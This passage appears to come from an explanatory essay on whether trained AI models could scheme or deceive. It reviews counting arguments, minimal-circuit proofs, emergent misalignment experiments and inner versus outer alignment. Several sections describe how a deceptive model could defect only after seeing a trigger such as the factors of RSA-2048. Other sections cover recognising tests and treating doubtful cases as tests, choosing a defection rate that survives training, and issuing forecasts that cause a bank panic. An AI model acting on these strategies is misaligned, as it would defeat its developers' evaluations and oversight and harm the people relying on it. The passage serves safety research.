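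He puts the probability at about 25 percent, but only for models that already pursue goals coherently, understand their situation and are somewhat better than humans. He also assumes they have had reinforcement learning on long, varied tasks after learning to predict text. These conditions favour scheming much more than supervised learning on i.i.d. data does. In a later debate about the argument, one of its defenders thought deception unlikely, though not impossible, in models trained only to predict.

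Carlsmith also shows that a large ratio may matter little. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every honest one. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of possible goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome this ratio, and a large training run may have over a million. But if a schemer and an honest model give identical answers throughout training, they have the same loss, and a million steps might not separate them. The example works only if scheming makes the answers slightly worse or gradient descent disfavours it in some other way.

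Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10 to the power of 430 million functions fit the training data perfectly. Of these, only about one in 10 to the power of 185 million gets more than half of all problems right. A counting argument therefore predicts that the network will fail on nearly every new problem, but it generalised.

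Ordinary training finds networks that do well on new data even though bad networks can exist nearby. Belrose and Pope describe experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on new data. Those networks classified the training data almost perfectly but got less than 53 percent right on a test where guessing would get 50 percent. They were often close in parameter space to a network that ordinary training had found, which scored 98.5 percent.

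### What should one count?

Hubinger replied that one should count programs or parameter settings instead of functions. Suppose a model is a one-megabyte file. A table that memorises the training data might take up half of it and leave 4 million bits free, so there are 2^(4 million) such files. A general rule that takes 1,000 bytes leaves almost 8 million bits free. Most of those bits do nothing, like comments in a program, but each setting of them counts as a separate file. Files with general rules therefore vastly outnumber files with memorised tables, so by this count networks should generalise. This agrees with the experiments on the parameter-function map, in which simple functions took up far more of parameter space than complex ones.

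Belrose and Pope's parody refutes the argument from counting functions, but not the argument from counting parameters. Nobody knows how to carry out the second count. It would have to compare the volume of parameter space occupied by networks that scheme with the volume occupied by networks that give the same answers honestly, and the experiments on simplicity bias do not distinguish between the two. Hubinger acknowledged that we don't understand the parameter space of real networks well enough.

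In the file example, a schemer benefits because it can use whatever goal happens to be in the free bits, but it also needs instructions for long-term planning and for deciding when to defect. An honest predictor may need neither. One therefore has to compare the total lengths of the two programs, a comparison that Christiano and Cohen could not settle for the universal prior.

*counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) illustrates the wider difficulty with Joseph Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if one chooses the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one chooses its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if one chooses its midpoint at random from anywhere in the circle. "At random" has no single meaning until one specifies how to draw the chord.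 Similarly, a count of possible AI goals depends on how one describes the goals and on how training selects among them.

The post's author adds that evolution regularly produces legs, even though perhaps only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs. One critic replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any reasonable way of describing goals, unless someone deliberately built a preference for them into the description. The author agreed that counting provides some evidence, but thought it should get less weight the further the description is from how developers actually train a system.

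Belrose and Pope reject the general principle of treating unknown possibilities as equally likely. They put the probability that scheming would arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Their case against counting functions is strong, but undermining an argument that schemers are likely doesn't by itself show that they are this rare.

### Does a schemer save space?

One participant in the debate argued that counting goals and comparing their simplicity amount to the same thing. A program that takes its goal from whatever happens to be in memory is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness as its goal. It will also end up with one of a very large number of goals, most of them nothing like helpfulness.

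Carlsmith doubts that the saving is large. A capable schemer has to understand honesty, human values and reward in detail to pass as an honest model, so both models must contain these concepts. The schemer saves space only if pointing to its goal takes fewer bits than pointing to the honest model's goal. For example, if both contain 10,000 concepts and can identify any of them by number, a pointer takes about 13 bits, so the schemer can save at most that much. For a model that only makes predictions, the saving could be even smaller, because "give the most accurate forecast" is already a short instruction.

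Hubinger and colleagues had argued that a deceptive model might also save space by looking up parts of the training objective in its inputs when it needs them, whereas a model that has fully adopted the objective has to store all of it. But an honest model can save space the same way if its goal is to pursue whatever training objective its inputs indicate.

Belrose and Pope also think the known biases of networks count against scheming. Networks tend to prefer functions whose outputs change slowly as the inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly in response to a subtle cue. Deep networks also behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which may be poorly suited to long chains of reasoning. These points have some force for small feedforward networks. But *Neural Redshift* showed that the preference for slowly changing functions depends on the architecture.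 Language models that write out their reasoning can also take many more steps.

### The cost of extra reasoning

A schemer has to do the task and also work out whether now is a good time to defect. Solomonoff's prior doesn't penalise the extra computation, because it doesn't depend on running time. In a network with a fixed number of layers and parameters, however, every calculation about defection uses capacity that could have improved the answer. If losing that capacity raises the schemer's loss, gradient descent will disfavour the schemer even without a separate bias towards speed.

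It is unclear how much reasoning about when to defect raises the loss. Hubinger and colleagues thought that on complex tasks, looking for opportunities to defect might take very little computation compared with solving the task, since a model could make a quick check and reason at length only when something looked promising. Carlsmith thinks the disadvantage of the extra reasoning probably outweighs any advantage of a simpler goal, which is one of his main reasons for hope. But he admits that both effects might be too small to matter compared with everything else that influences training.

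The capacity that scheming takes up might matter more early in training, when the model is weak and has little to spare. That could prevent a schemer from forming at first. If the model later became capable enough to scheme using little of its capacity, gradient descent would still have to turn it into a schemer through small changes that each improve its answers. Carlsmith takes this obstacle seriously, but he worries that schemer-like goals are so varied that one may lie close to whatever imperfect goal the model has at the time.

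### Could the smallest circuit deceive?

If the extra reasoning needed for deception takes a lot of computation, perhaps a strong enough penalty on computation would exclude deception altogether. Hubinger and colleagues conjectured in 2019 that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem could be a learned optimiser. A *circuit* here is an arrangement of logic gates without loops, and its size is the number of gates. Gates used to look for opportunities to defect seem wasted, so the smallest circuit should not contain them.

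Later that year, Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that this need not be so. He assumes that, for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit that does well enough on average works by learning, meaning that it searches for a good policy for the task it is given and then runs that policy. He also assumes that the policy it finds is deceptive for at least one of these tasks. He then combines the tasks into a single large one, which gives the circuit one of them at random. Doing well on the large task requires the same average performance as before, so the same circuit is still the smallest that does well enough. It therefore runs a deceptive policy whenever it is given a task for which it finds one.

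Training on i.i.d. data could favour a circuit that learns, because each example could be a complete learning problem from a fixed distribution, such as "classify this image using these labelled ones". A circuit that stores a separate solution to every problem is smaller when there are few problems, but it grows with each one. Suppose a stored solution takes a million gates and a circuit that can learn takes a trillion, because without loops it needs separate gates for every step of learning. The circuit that learns is smaller if there are more than a million problems.

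The second assumption is less obvious. Hubinger defends it by arguing that selecting for a small circuit doesn't make the circuit select for small policies. The smallest circuit that can search for a policy might do so by looking for a simple one, and he thinks simple policies for complex tasks may well be deceptive. To prevent this, developers would need a penalty that the learned search also applied to the policies it found.

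A critic doubted the first assumption. People use machine learning because they can't write good solutions by hand, but the smallest circuit is by definition the best possible, so it could contain good solutions that nobody knows how to write and choose among them with a series of simple tests. Hubinger replied that this becomes unworkable for very large sets of tasks. For example, it is hard to see how a circuit could minimise any convex function it receives more efficiently than by something like gradient descent.

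Another commenter noticed that the proof uses no property of deception, so it would work equally well for any other behaviour that occurs on one of the tasks. Hubinger has shown that if a set of tasks can make the smallest circuit deceptive, so can a single task, but he hasn't shown that such a set or task exists. The conclusion depends almost entirely on his two assumptions. His argument is still a good reason not to rely on a computation penalty alone, and he accepts that such a penalty could be part of a solution.

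### Networks that learn to learn

Training does produce networks that can learn new tasks without any change to their parameters, as language models do with in-context learning. Hubinger and colleagues cite earlier work by Wang and others and by Duan and others, who used reinforcement learning to train networks that adapted to new environments in this way. Hubinger and colleagues considered such networks the closest thing to learned optimisers in the research of the time.

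*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) explains why ordinary prediction can lead to this. Suppose each training sequence comes from a source chosen at random, and the network has to predict every symbol from the previous ones. The predictor with the lowest average log loss is the Bayesian mixture of the sources. If half the sequences come from a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time and half from a coin that lands heads 10 percent of the time, the best first forecast is a 50 percent chance of heads. After one head, the first coin is nine times as likely as the second, and the best forecast rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent. A network that achieves the lowest possible loss must make the same forecasts, so its activations have to update the probability of each source.

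Grau-Moya and colleagues (*Learning Universal Predictors*, 2024) extended this idea to a very broad range of sources. To get networks to approximate Solomonoff's forecasts, they trained them on sequences produced by programs of limited length and running time on a universal Turing machine. They concluded that such data can teach networks universal prediction strategies. This partly supports the worry that i.i.d. training could lead to a universal prior. But the limit on running time excludes programs that simulate a universe for billions of years, and a network that approximates a mixture of programs' forecasts need not run any of those programs.

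The approximation itself can fail in rare cases. Li and Teng consider a predictor whose expected total log loss exceeds that of the ideal mixture by at most η bits. If a source has prior weight w, the predictor's cumulative squared error on that source is at most about

1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

The second term comes from the approximation. If η is 0.001 and w is one in a billion, the second term is about a million, while the first is only about 30. However, the approximation adds an error only of the order of η when averaged over all sources according to their weights.

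Li and Teng use a simple construction to show that errors of this size are possible. After an opening sequence that occurs with probability one in a billion, the predictor uses coin tosses for its next million forecasts. Each coin toss adds at most one bit of log loss when the opening occurs, so the average total increase is at most 0.001 bits. On a source that always produces this opening, the predictor then fails a million times in a row. If the forecasts were confidently false and gave the truth a probability of 1/1,000, each would add up to about 10 bits, so 100,000 of them would still fit within the same average. Li and Teng do not discuss malign predictors, and their result does not suggest that training favours one.

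Putnam's argument implies that no computable predictor can have a finite η for the full Solomonoff prior over an unlimited sequence. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites Sterkenburg for the broader claim that computable approximations lose all of the prior's optimality properties. For real networks, the bound is useful only for limited classes of programs or sequences of limited length.

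### Looking ahead in chess

Learning from a prompt need not involve search, because a network could update its forecasts without comparing possible actions. Chess provides better evidence of something like search. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a network that can play chess well without a built-in search procedure would plausibly have to learn one.

Jenner and colleagues (2024) tested this on the network that chooses moves for Leela Chess Zero, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They selected tactical puzzles that have a single best line of play and are hard to solve without considering future moves. One of their methods, *activation patching*, replaces part of a network's internal activity with activity from another input to test whether that part affects the output. Activity at the squares where pieces would land later in the best line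 had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of next move. So the network represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one.

Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, which is closer to what people usually mean by search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that it considers more than one line. The network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varied a great deal with the position.

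Such a mechanism does not always determine what the network does. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the earlier analyses on "forgotten" puzzles, in which the correct move loses most of its probability by the final output. It tested whether the network's look-ahead had failed or something else had overruled it, and concluded that learned priors can override look-ahead. A researcher who finds a search process inside a network therefore cannot assume that the network will output the search's result.

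The chess network looks ahead to find good moves, which is what its training rewarded. None of this shows that it has a goal of its own. There is no sign that it ranks outcomes outside the game or plays well as a means to something else. A malign predictor would need a model of the people who use its forecasts, a preference about what they do, and outputs that depend on that preference.

Belrose and Pope doubt that internal search would naturally develop into such a predictor. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to cause a malpractice lawsuit. If it generates enough plans, it will find one that exploits the classifier's mistakes, such as cleaning the operating theatre forever and never operating. The search wouldn't favour blackmail or hacking, because the classifier learned from ordinary medical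 plans and wouldn't give such a plan an extreme score.

The example shows that a system can have a search and a scoring rule without having a coherent goal. But the hospital system is safe from scheming largely because its classifier scores descriptions of plans and doesn't predict their consequences. If a system accurately predicted those consequences and ranked its plans by them, its highest-ranked plan might be one that deceived its users.

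## Is deployment data ever drawn from the training distribution?

A network that planned to deceive its users would do best to behave well until training ended, so it would need some sign that training had ended. Strictly i.i.d. data contain no such sign. Developers come closest to i.i.d. data when they collect all the inputs in one pool, shuffle them, train on some and use the model on the rest. Few real systems work this way. In a 2024 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, the lecturer says that training and test distributions never match in the real world. Even datasets of billions of images don't solve the problem, partly because the world keeps changing after collection ends.

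An ordinary image classifier only loses some accuracy because of this, but a deceptive model could use the difference as a signal.

### Waiting for a factorisation

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes, published as part of a factoring challenge. Nobody had announced its factors when Hubinger discussed it in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, but he thought someone probably would one day. Checking a factorisation is much easier than finding one. It takes a few seconds to confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, and the gap becomes enormous for numbers the size of RSA-2048.

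Christiano imagined a model that behaves well unless its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. He used the example to show a limit of *adversarial training*, in which a second model searches for inputs that make the first behave badly, and developers train the first to behave well on them. Even an adversary that understood the model perfectly could not produce the triggering input, because it would have to factor the number. Once someone publishes the factors, they might appear in a news article that the model receives as input.

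Hubinger points out that any condition would work if it is easier to check than to bring about. A model that has learned from web text could look for a late date, but developers can write a false date into a training example. They can't do the same with the factors of RSA-2048, which are unknown. The condition could also be one that may never hold, such as a text whose cryptographic hash is all zeros. RSA-2048 certainly has factors, so one can prove that some input would trigger a model that looks for them, but perhaps nobody can prove that a text with the all-zero hash exists.

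Christiano suggested letting the adversary describe an input without producing it, for example "a text that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Somebody then has to judge how the model would behave on such a text without running the model on it. Hubinger thinks this may be feasible, but only with good tools for examining the inside of the model.

Randomly shuffling data between training and use helps against cues that recur. Suppose developers collect a million questions and toss a coin for each to decide whether it goes into training or use. If a cue appears in 20 of the questions, the chance that all 20 end up in use is about one in a million. Training will almost certainly include the cue, so gradient descent can correct a model that misbehaves in response to it. Shuffling can't do much about a cue that appears only once, because it has a 50 percent chance of ending up in use. If the developers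 instead train on last year's questions and use the model on this year's, a cue that first appeared this year will be missing from training however often it occurs.

The developers also need to have the whole pool of questions before training begins. A question to a chatbot about this morning's news could not have been in it. Shuffling the questions achieves little if the model also has a clock, a web browser or a memory of how many questions it has answered. Hubinger concludes that an i.i.d. guarantee seems to require that there be no detectable difference between training and use, which is especially hard to arrange when a model is searching for one.

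### Forecasts that change the outcome

People act on a model's answers, and their actions affect what it has to predict next. Lukas Finnveden discusses this in *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, using the example of a learner that predicts everything a camera will record. If people change their plans in response to its forecasts, it might get the lowest loss by issuing forecasts that lead them to make the world as predictable as possible, and Finnveden notes that the world would be fairly predictable if everyone were dead.

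A smaller example shows how accuracy can favour a harmful forecast. Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability that a bank will fail. If the published figure is below 50 percent, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 2 percent. Otherwise, they panic and withdraw their money, and the bank fails with probability 98 percent. Forecasts of 2 percent and 98 percent are both correct and have the same expected log loss, about 0.14 bits, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the calm outcome. If a panic instead made the bank fail with probability 99 percent, a forecast of 99 percent would have an expected loss of only 0.08 bits, and the forecaster would be most accurate by publishing it and causing the panic.

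According to Finnveden, if a single forecast has the lowest loss, the loss function alone determines what an optimal model does. If several forecasts tie, one has to check whether every combination of them would be acceptable. He argues that neither problem comes from a malign prior, because both remain when the model predicts as well as possible. The error bounds for Solomonoff's prior can fail when the forecaster affects its own data, so they don't help here either.

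Whether training would find the harmful forecast is less clear. Finnveden imagines a network that gets a small penalty whenever it predicts a certain label, and then gets ten easy questions. He expects it to learn not to predict that label, even though doing so would lower its total loss, because each such prediction pushes the parameters away from the label, and the later success on easy questions does not reinforce the choice that led to them. He expects reinforcement learning to be different, because a robot trained that way can earn more reward by controlling the challenges it will face.

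In the bank example, gradient descent takes each outcome as given and moves the forecast towards it. If the network's forecast starts at 30 percent, the bank will survive nearly every time and the forecast will drift down to 2 percent. If it starts at 70 percent, panics will follow and the forecast will drift up to 99 percent. Gradient descent doesn't compare the two outcomes in either case, so inductive bias determines which forecast the network ends up with, and this can be the harmful one even if the network isn't trying to influence anybody.

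A commenter on Finnveden's post mostly accepted his argument for plain gradient descent but pointed out that developers usually run a second search around it, adjusting settings such as the learning rate and keeping whatever works best. That search could have the opposite effect. If developers trained many forecasters, each with its own bank, and kept the one with the lowest loss, they would tend to keep one that causes panics.

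Random assignment doesn't solve this problem unless all the answers are fixed before anyone uses the model's outputs. The answers are fixed for old photographs with known labels, but not for forecasts about next year. Developers could keep a random selection of forecasts secret and score only those, which would remove any advantage from influencing events. But the scores would then measure how accurate forecasts are when nobody reads them. A forecast of a traffic jam might be correct if kept secret but wrong if published, because drivers would take another road.

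### Questions that matter more

A model may also behave very differently on different inputs from the same distribution. Suppose a company uses a model to answer a million questions. A hundred of them decide payments of 10 million dollars each, and the rest decide payments of 10 dollars each. The model makes 100 mistakes, an error rate of 1 in 10,000, and each mistake costs the whole payment. If the mistakes are random, the company should expect to lose about 101,000 dollars. If they are on the 100 largest payments, it loses a billion dollars.

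Hubinger considered the possibility that a deceptive model has the strongest incentive to defect on the inputs where defection does the most harm. The result can then be worse than an i.i.d. guarantee suggests, even when the data are i.i.d. Abram Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, makes a similar point about priors that predict well on average, and suggests that a formal theory might weight each error by its importance.

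Shuffling gives the training set, on average, the same proportion of important questions as the full set, but if only 100 in a million are important, a small training sample may contain none. People who know which questions are important can check all 100. This is harder if the model treats different questions as important.

Hubinger also objected to Christiano's original proposal that a deceptive model might care more about the answers it gives in use than about those it gives in training. If it can't tell them apart, it has to gamble, as Kokotajlo's hypothetical policy does. Hubinger analysed how much the i.i.d. assumption would then be worth. Suppose a model gives n answers in training and m in use. If one starts out considering every failure rate between 0 and 1 equally likely, then after n answers without a failure the chance of at least one failure in use is

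m / (n + m + 1).

Suppose a model can vary how often it defects, and let c be the probability that it behaves well on each input. The chance that it behaves well on all n training inputs and then defects on at least one of m deployment inputs is cⁿ(1 − cᵐ), which is greatest when cᵐ = n/(n + m). The table gives both results for a long training run.

| Answers in use for each training answer | Chance of a failure in use, if all rates were equally likely and training was clean | Highest chance that a gambling model passes training and then defects |
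|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 91% | 72% |
| 100 | 99% | 95% |

The figures in the middle column depend on the starting assumption, and they are lower for someone who thinks the failure rate may well be exactly zero. Those in the last column don't depend on it, but they apply only if training has already produced a model that gambles. Hubinger concludes that an i.i.d. guarantee makes people fairly safe if training is much longer than use, but that this condition is hard to meet. The guarantee improves considerably if people can recover from a single failure.

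### Recognising a test

A model might not need to wait for a mathematical breakthrough if it can recognise when people are testing it, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. A commenter on the forum post *broadening the training set for alignment* writes that Anthropic tried a few ways of reducing this ability in its model Claude Opus 4.5, without success. The commenter adds that other recent models are also quite good at recognising tests, though they apparently mistake ordinary use for a test more often. This is a second-hand report, and recognising a test does not show that a model has a hidden goal.

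Missing a test would be much worse for a deceptive model than mistaking ordinary use for a test. Suppose the model misbehaves whenever it believes that nobody is testing it, and any misbehaviour in a test exposes it. If it recognises 99 percent of tests, it has only about a 0.004 percent chance of getting through 1,000 of them. It would need to recognise about 99.93 percent to have an even chance. But if it mistakes 90 percent of ordinary uses for tests, it can still misbehave in the other 10 percent, so its best strategy is to treat every doubtful case as a test. A high rate of false positives is therefore not very reassuring, and what matters is how often a model fails to recognise a test.

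If people check a random sample of a model's real answers, nothing in the inputs distinguishes the answers that get checked from the rest. However, developers also want to know what a model would do with a stolen password or a chance to disable its monitoring. They can't wait for such situations to arise in real use, so they have to invent them, and the invented situations may look different from real ones.

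### Inner or outer alignment?

Researchers disagree about what has gone wrong when a model behaves well in training and badly in use. *Outer alignment* concerns whether the loss function specifies the right goal, and *inner alignment* concerns whether the trained model pursues that goal. Hubinger defined a loss function as outer aligned "at optimum" if every model that performs optimally on it is aligned with our goals. By this standard he rejected two proposals that rely on prediction, one for a system that only answers science and engineering questions and one in which people study what a predictor has learned. He reasoned that optimal prediction means Bayesian inference with a universal prior, and that this prior is probably malign.

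Finnveden replies that imitating a person also means predicting what that person will do, so the same reasoning would count against imitation, which Hubinger had considered outer aligned. He also points out that different universal priors make different predictions, so they can't all be optimal. The prior that does best on everything the model ever encounters can't be malign, because any answer altered to gain power would be wrong. But nobody can tell whether a model is optimal, since a malign one may do well on the training and validation data and give altered answers only later. Finnveden therefore counts malign priors as a failure of inner alignment. Shah agrees, for the simpler reason that Solomonoff's prior is malign in the usual sense only while data are limited.

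This argument depends on a definition of everything the model might encounter, which Finnveden found surprisingly hard to provide. Unlike the rules of chess, which determine who has won, a language model's training text doesn't determine the correct continuation of a new prompt. His most precise suggestion is to go back to some point in the past, consider all the ways quantum events could have made history unfold since then, and keep the histories in which researchers trained the same model on the same text. Each history contains further text that the researchers didn't use, and the average over all of it defines the right answers. He admitted this is contrived. A prompt containing the factors of RSA-2048 might also pick out a very strange set of histories, and he wasn't sure whether that would matter.

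In the discussion under *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, John Wentworth argues that an objective has no definite meaning without the data and the prior. Swapping "true" and "false" in a classifier's loss function has exactly the same result as swapping them in the dataset, so a bad objective can't be distinguished from bad data. If developers specify the objective, data and prior correctly, the best possible model is good by definition. On this view, the only remaining inner alignment problem is that real training algorithms search imperfectly, and a learned optimiser might exploit that to survive when better models exist.

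Wentworth's main example is Dr Nefarious, who knows that people will ask a model what he is going to do and will act on the answer. He can choose his behaviour so that an accurate prediction makes them do what he wants. A wrong prediction would avoid this, but it would be useless. Wentworth thinks the real problem is that we don't know what answer we want, even though there seems to be a malign agent inside the model. He says something similar about self-fulfilling prophecies and the malign universal prior.

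Demski was not persuaded that this makes them purely outer alignment problems, because a problem can be both outer and inner. He also argued that Wentworth's division works only if one can calculate the score of every candidate model. In practice, the true score depends on inputs that nobody has seen yet. The learning algorithm has to fill in the missing information with its prior and its search procedure, which together make up its inductive bias, and learned optimisers might arise at this step. Wentworth answered that people have to solve the outer part of such a problem anyway, and that once they have, only the exploitation of imperfect search remains.

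Demski thinks the core of inner alignment is that nobody has a strong argument to rule out harmful learned optimisers. He criticises researchers who look for reasons why a particular story about deception would not apply. One believed the problem could arise only in systems trained to pursue goals, not in networks like GPT that only learn to predict. Demski replied that we have little idea when learned optimisers can arise.

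None of these researchers disputes that a model which waits for the factors of RSA-2048 would be dangerous, but their views suggest different diagnoses and remedies:

| View | What went wrong | Where to look for a remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Finnveden | The loss function was acceptable, but training did not find a model that is optimal on later inputs | The training procedure, its inductive bias, and ways to tell whether a model is really optimal |
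| Wentworth | The objective, data and prior together did not favour a good model over this one | A better specification of all three, then a search that learned optimisers cannot exploit |
| Demski | Nothing ruled out a harmful learned optimiser | A strong argument that connects what training selects for with what the resulting model pursues |

Finnveden acknowledges that he was mostly clarifying terminology, and much of the dispute seems to be about words, but different cases need different remedies. A better inductive bias won't fix the bank forecaster if the most accurate forecast causes a panic, so developers would have to change what they reward or how people use the forecasts. With RSA-2048, a penalty for misbehaving once the factors appear would have no effect in training, because no training input contains them. Developers would instead have to influence which model training finds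 when two models score equally well on every input the developers can produce.

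## What have experiments shown about how trained models generalise?

Ordinary training often produces models that score equally well on every available test but behave very differently on other inputs. Researchers have shown this for image classifiers and language models, though usually with inputs from outside the training distribution. Hubinger's argument concerns inputs from inside it, so each experiment's relevance to that argument depends on where its test inputs came from.

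### Fifty networks with the same score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained a ResNet-50 image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed between runs. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network called BiT, all from the same starting parameters. They tested the networks on held-out ImageNet photographs and on two kinds of harder images, which were artificially damaged ImageNet photographs and images from ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets.

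| Test images | From the training distribution? | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet | Yes | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Coarse pixels | No | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | No | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | No | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | No | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The lower averages are the usual result of distribution shift, but the standard deviations show that networks with practically the same held-out accuracy handle damaged images differently. On coarse pixels, the standard deviation of the ResNet-50s' accuracy is about 24 times as large as on ordinary photographs. Held-out accuracy also poorly predicted which networks would handle damaged images best. D'Amour and colleagues call this *underspecification*. The training procedure can return many predictors with equally good held-out performance, and an arbitrary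 choice, such as the random seed, determines which one the developer gets.

Another of their measurements is closer to Hubinger's concern. Pairs of the ResNet-50s disagreed, on average, on 16 percent of the ordinary held-out photographs, so networks with equal accuracy can behave differently even on i.i.d. inputs. However, each network is wrong about 24 percent of the time, so this much disagreement would be expected if the networks made ordinary errors on partly different photographs, and there is no evidence that the errors fell where they would do the most harm.

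D'Amour and colleagues also looked for such differences in medical systems. They trained ten versions of a classifier for skin conditions and divided its ordinary test set by skin type. For one type, which made up about a fifth of the test images, accuracy varied between versions more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.03), but for three others it did not. One such result in four is weak evidence, and the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory. The result was clearer for ten versions of a system that detects eye disease, but it again involved distribution shift, since performance varied more on images from a type of camera that was absent from training.

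### Patterns that people do not see

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a network misclassifies it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of these mistakes come from real patterns in the data. They define a *feature* as a function f of the input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. If the label y is 1 or −1, a feature is useful when

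average of y f(x) > 0,

and robustly useful when this remains true after the worst permitted alteration δ of each input:

average of the minimum over δ of y f(x + δ) > 0.

A *non-robust feature* meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, each on average 0.02 units brighter than the overall mean in pictures of cats and 0.02 units darker in pictures of dogs, and each varying independently with a standard deviation of 1 unit. A single pixel is almost useless for telling cats from dogs. But the sum of all the pixels' differences from that mean averages 200 for cats and −200 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 98 percent of the time. If someone darkens every pixel of a cat picture by 0.04 units, the sum averages −200 and its sign is wrong about 98 percent of the time.

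To find out whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues relabelled each CIFAR-10 training photograph with a random category, then altered it slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that category. A person would see, for example, a dog with the label "ship". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. It got 63.3 percent right, compared with 95.3 percent after ordinary training and 10 percent for guessing.

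A possible explanation is that some visible features had leaked into the new labels. A second version therefore assigned the new categories by a fixed rule. For example, every dog might be relabelled as a ship. Visible features now pointed to the wrong answer, but the network still got 43.7 percent right.

The result is informative because the test photographs did not come from the same distribution as the altered training pictures. The network had learned patterns from apparently mislabelled pictures that also worked on ordinary ones. A classifier can therefore do well on i.i.d. data partly by using patterns that people would not think to check.

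The explanation doesn't cover every case. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of a particular set of parameters. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for both kinds. Neither kind requires the network to have a goal. Because somebody has to construct adversarial examples, they provide little evidence about failures on i.i.d. inputs.

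### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models (trained existing models further) on a small dataset of programming requests answered with code that contained security holes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. Betley and colleagues called this effect *emergent misalignment*. It was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

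The experiment had two controls. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause it. Fine-tuning on insecure code did not have the effect either when the examples presented the code as educational. The second control is more revealing, because it suggests that the effect depends on the context in which the model learns to write insecure code as well as on the code itself.

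The questions that revealed the misbehaviour were far outside the fine-tuning distribution. A held-out set of programming requests would not distinguish a model that only writes insecure code from one that is malicious in general, because both would write insecure code. Inductive bias therefore determines which of them training produces, just as it determines the choice between the engineer's line and her curve.

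In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues report that experts surveyed before the discovery of this bias was published found the result highly unexpected. The paper also introduces new datasets for studying the effect, including bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) found the effect under a range of other conditions, including reinforcement learning.

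### The narrow solution and the general one

A model can fit a set of bad medical answers by misbehaving only when it gives medical advice, or by misbehaving on every subject. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared these two solutions in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. To get the narrow one, they had to add a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other subjects. The general solution had a lower loss on the training data, a smaller change in parameters (measured by its *norm*), and greater stability under small disturbances.

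This is an unusually direct measurement of an inductive bias. Suppose both solutions fit the data equally well, but the general one needs a parameter change of size 2 and the narrow one a change of size 3. If the penalty is 0.01 times the square of the size, it is 0.04 for the general solution and 0.09 for the narrow one, so training favours the general solution. When the general solution also has a lower training loss, the data slightly favour it too, so comparing sizes at equal loss gives cleaner evidence of bias.

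In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to reach the narrow solution without such a penalty by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong run that both behaved better in general and had a similar or lower training loss. This agrees with Soligo and colleagues' result, although a search over schedules can't rule out a minimum with both properties.

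Changing which parameters training can adjust works better. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice in one domain and counted unsafe answers both there and in other domains. Let p be the rate in the training domain and q the rate in another domain. Across models and training settings, they found that approximately

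Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. The slope β measures how strongly unsafe behaviour carries over.

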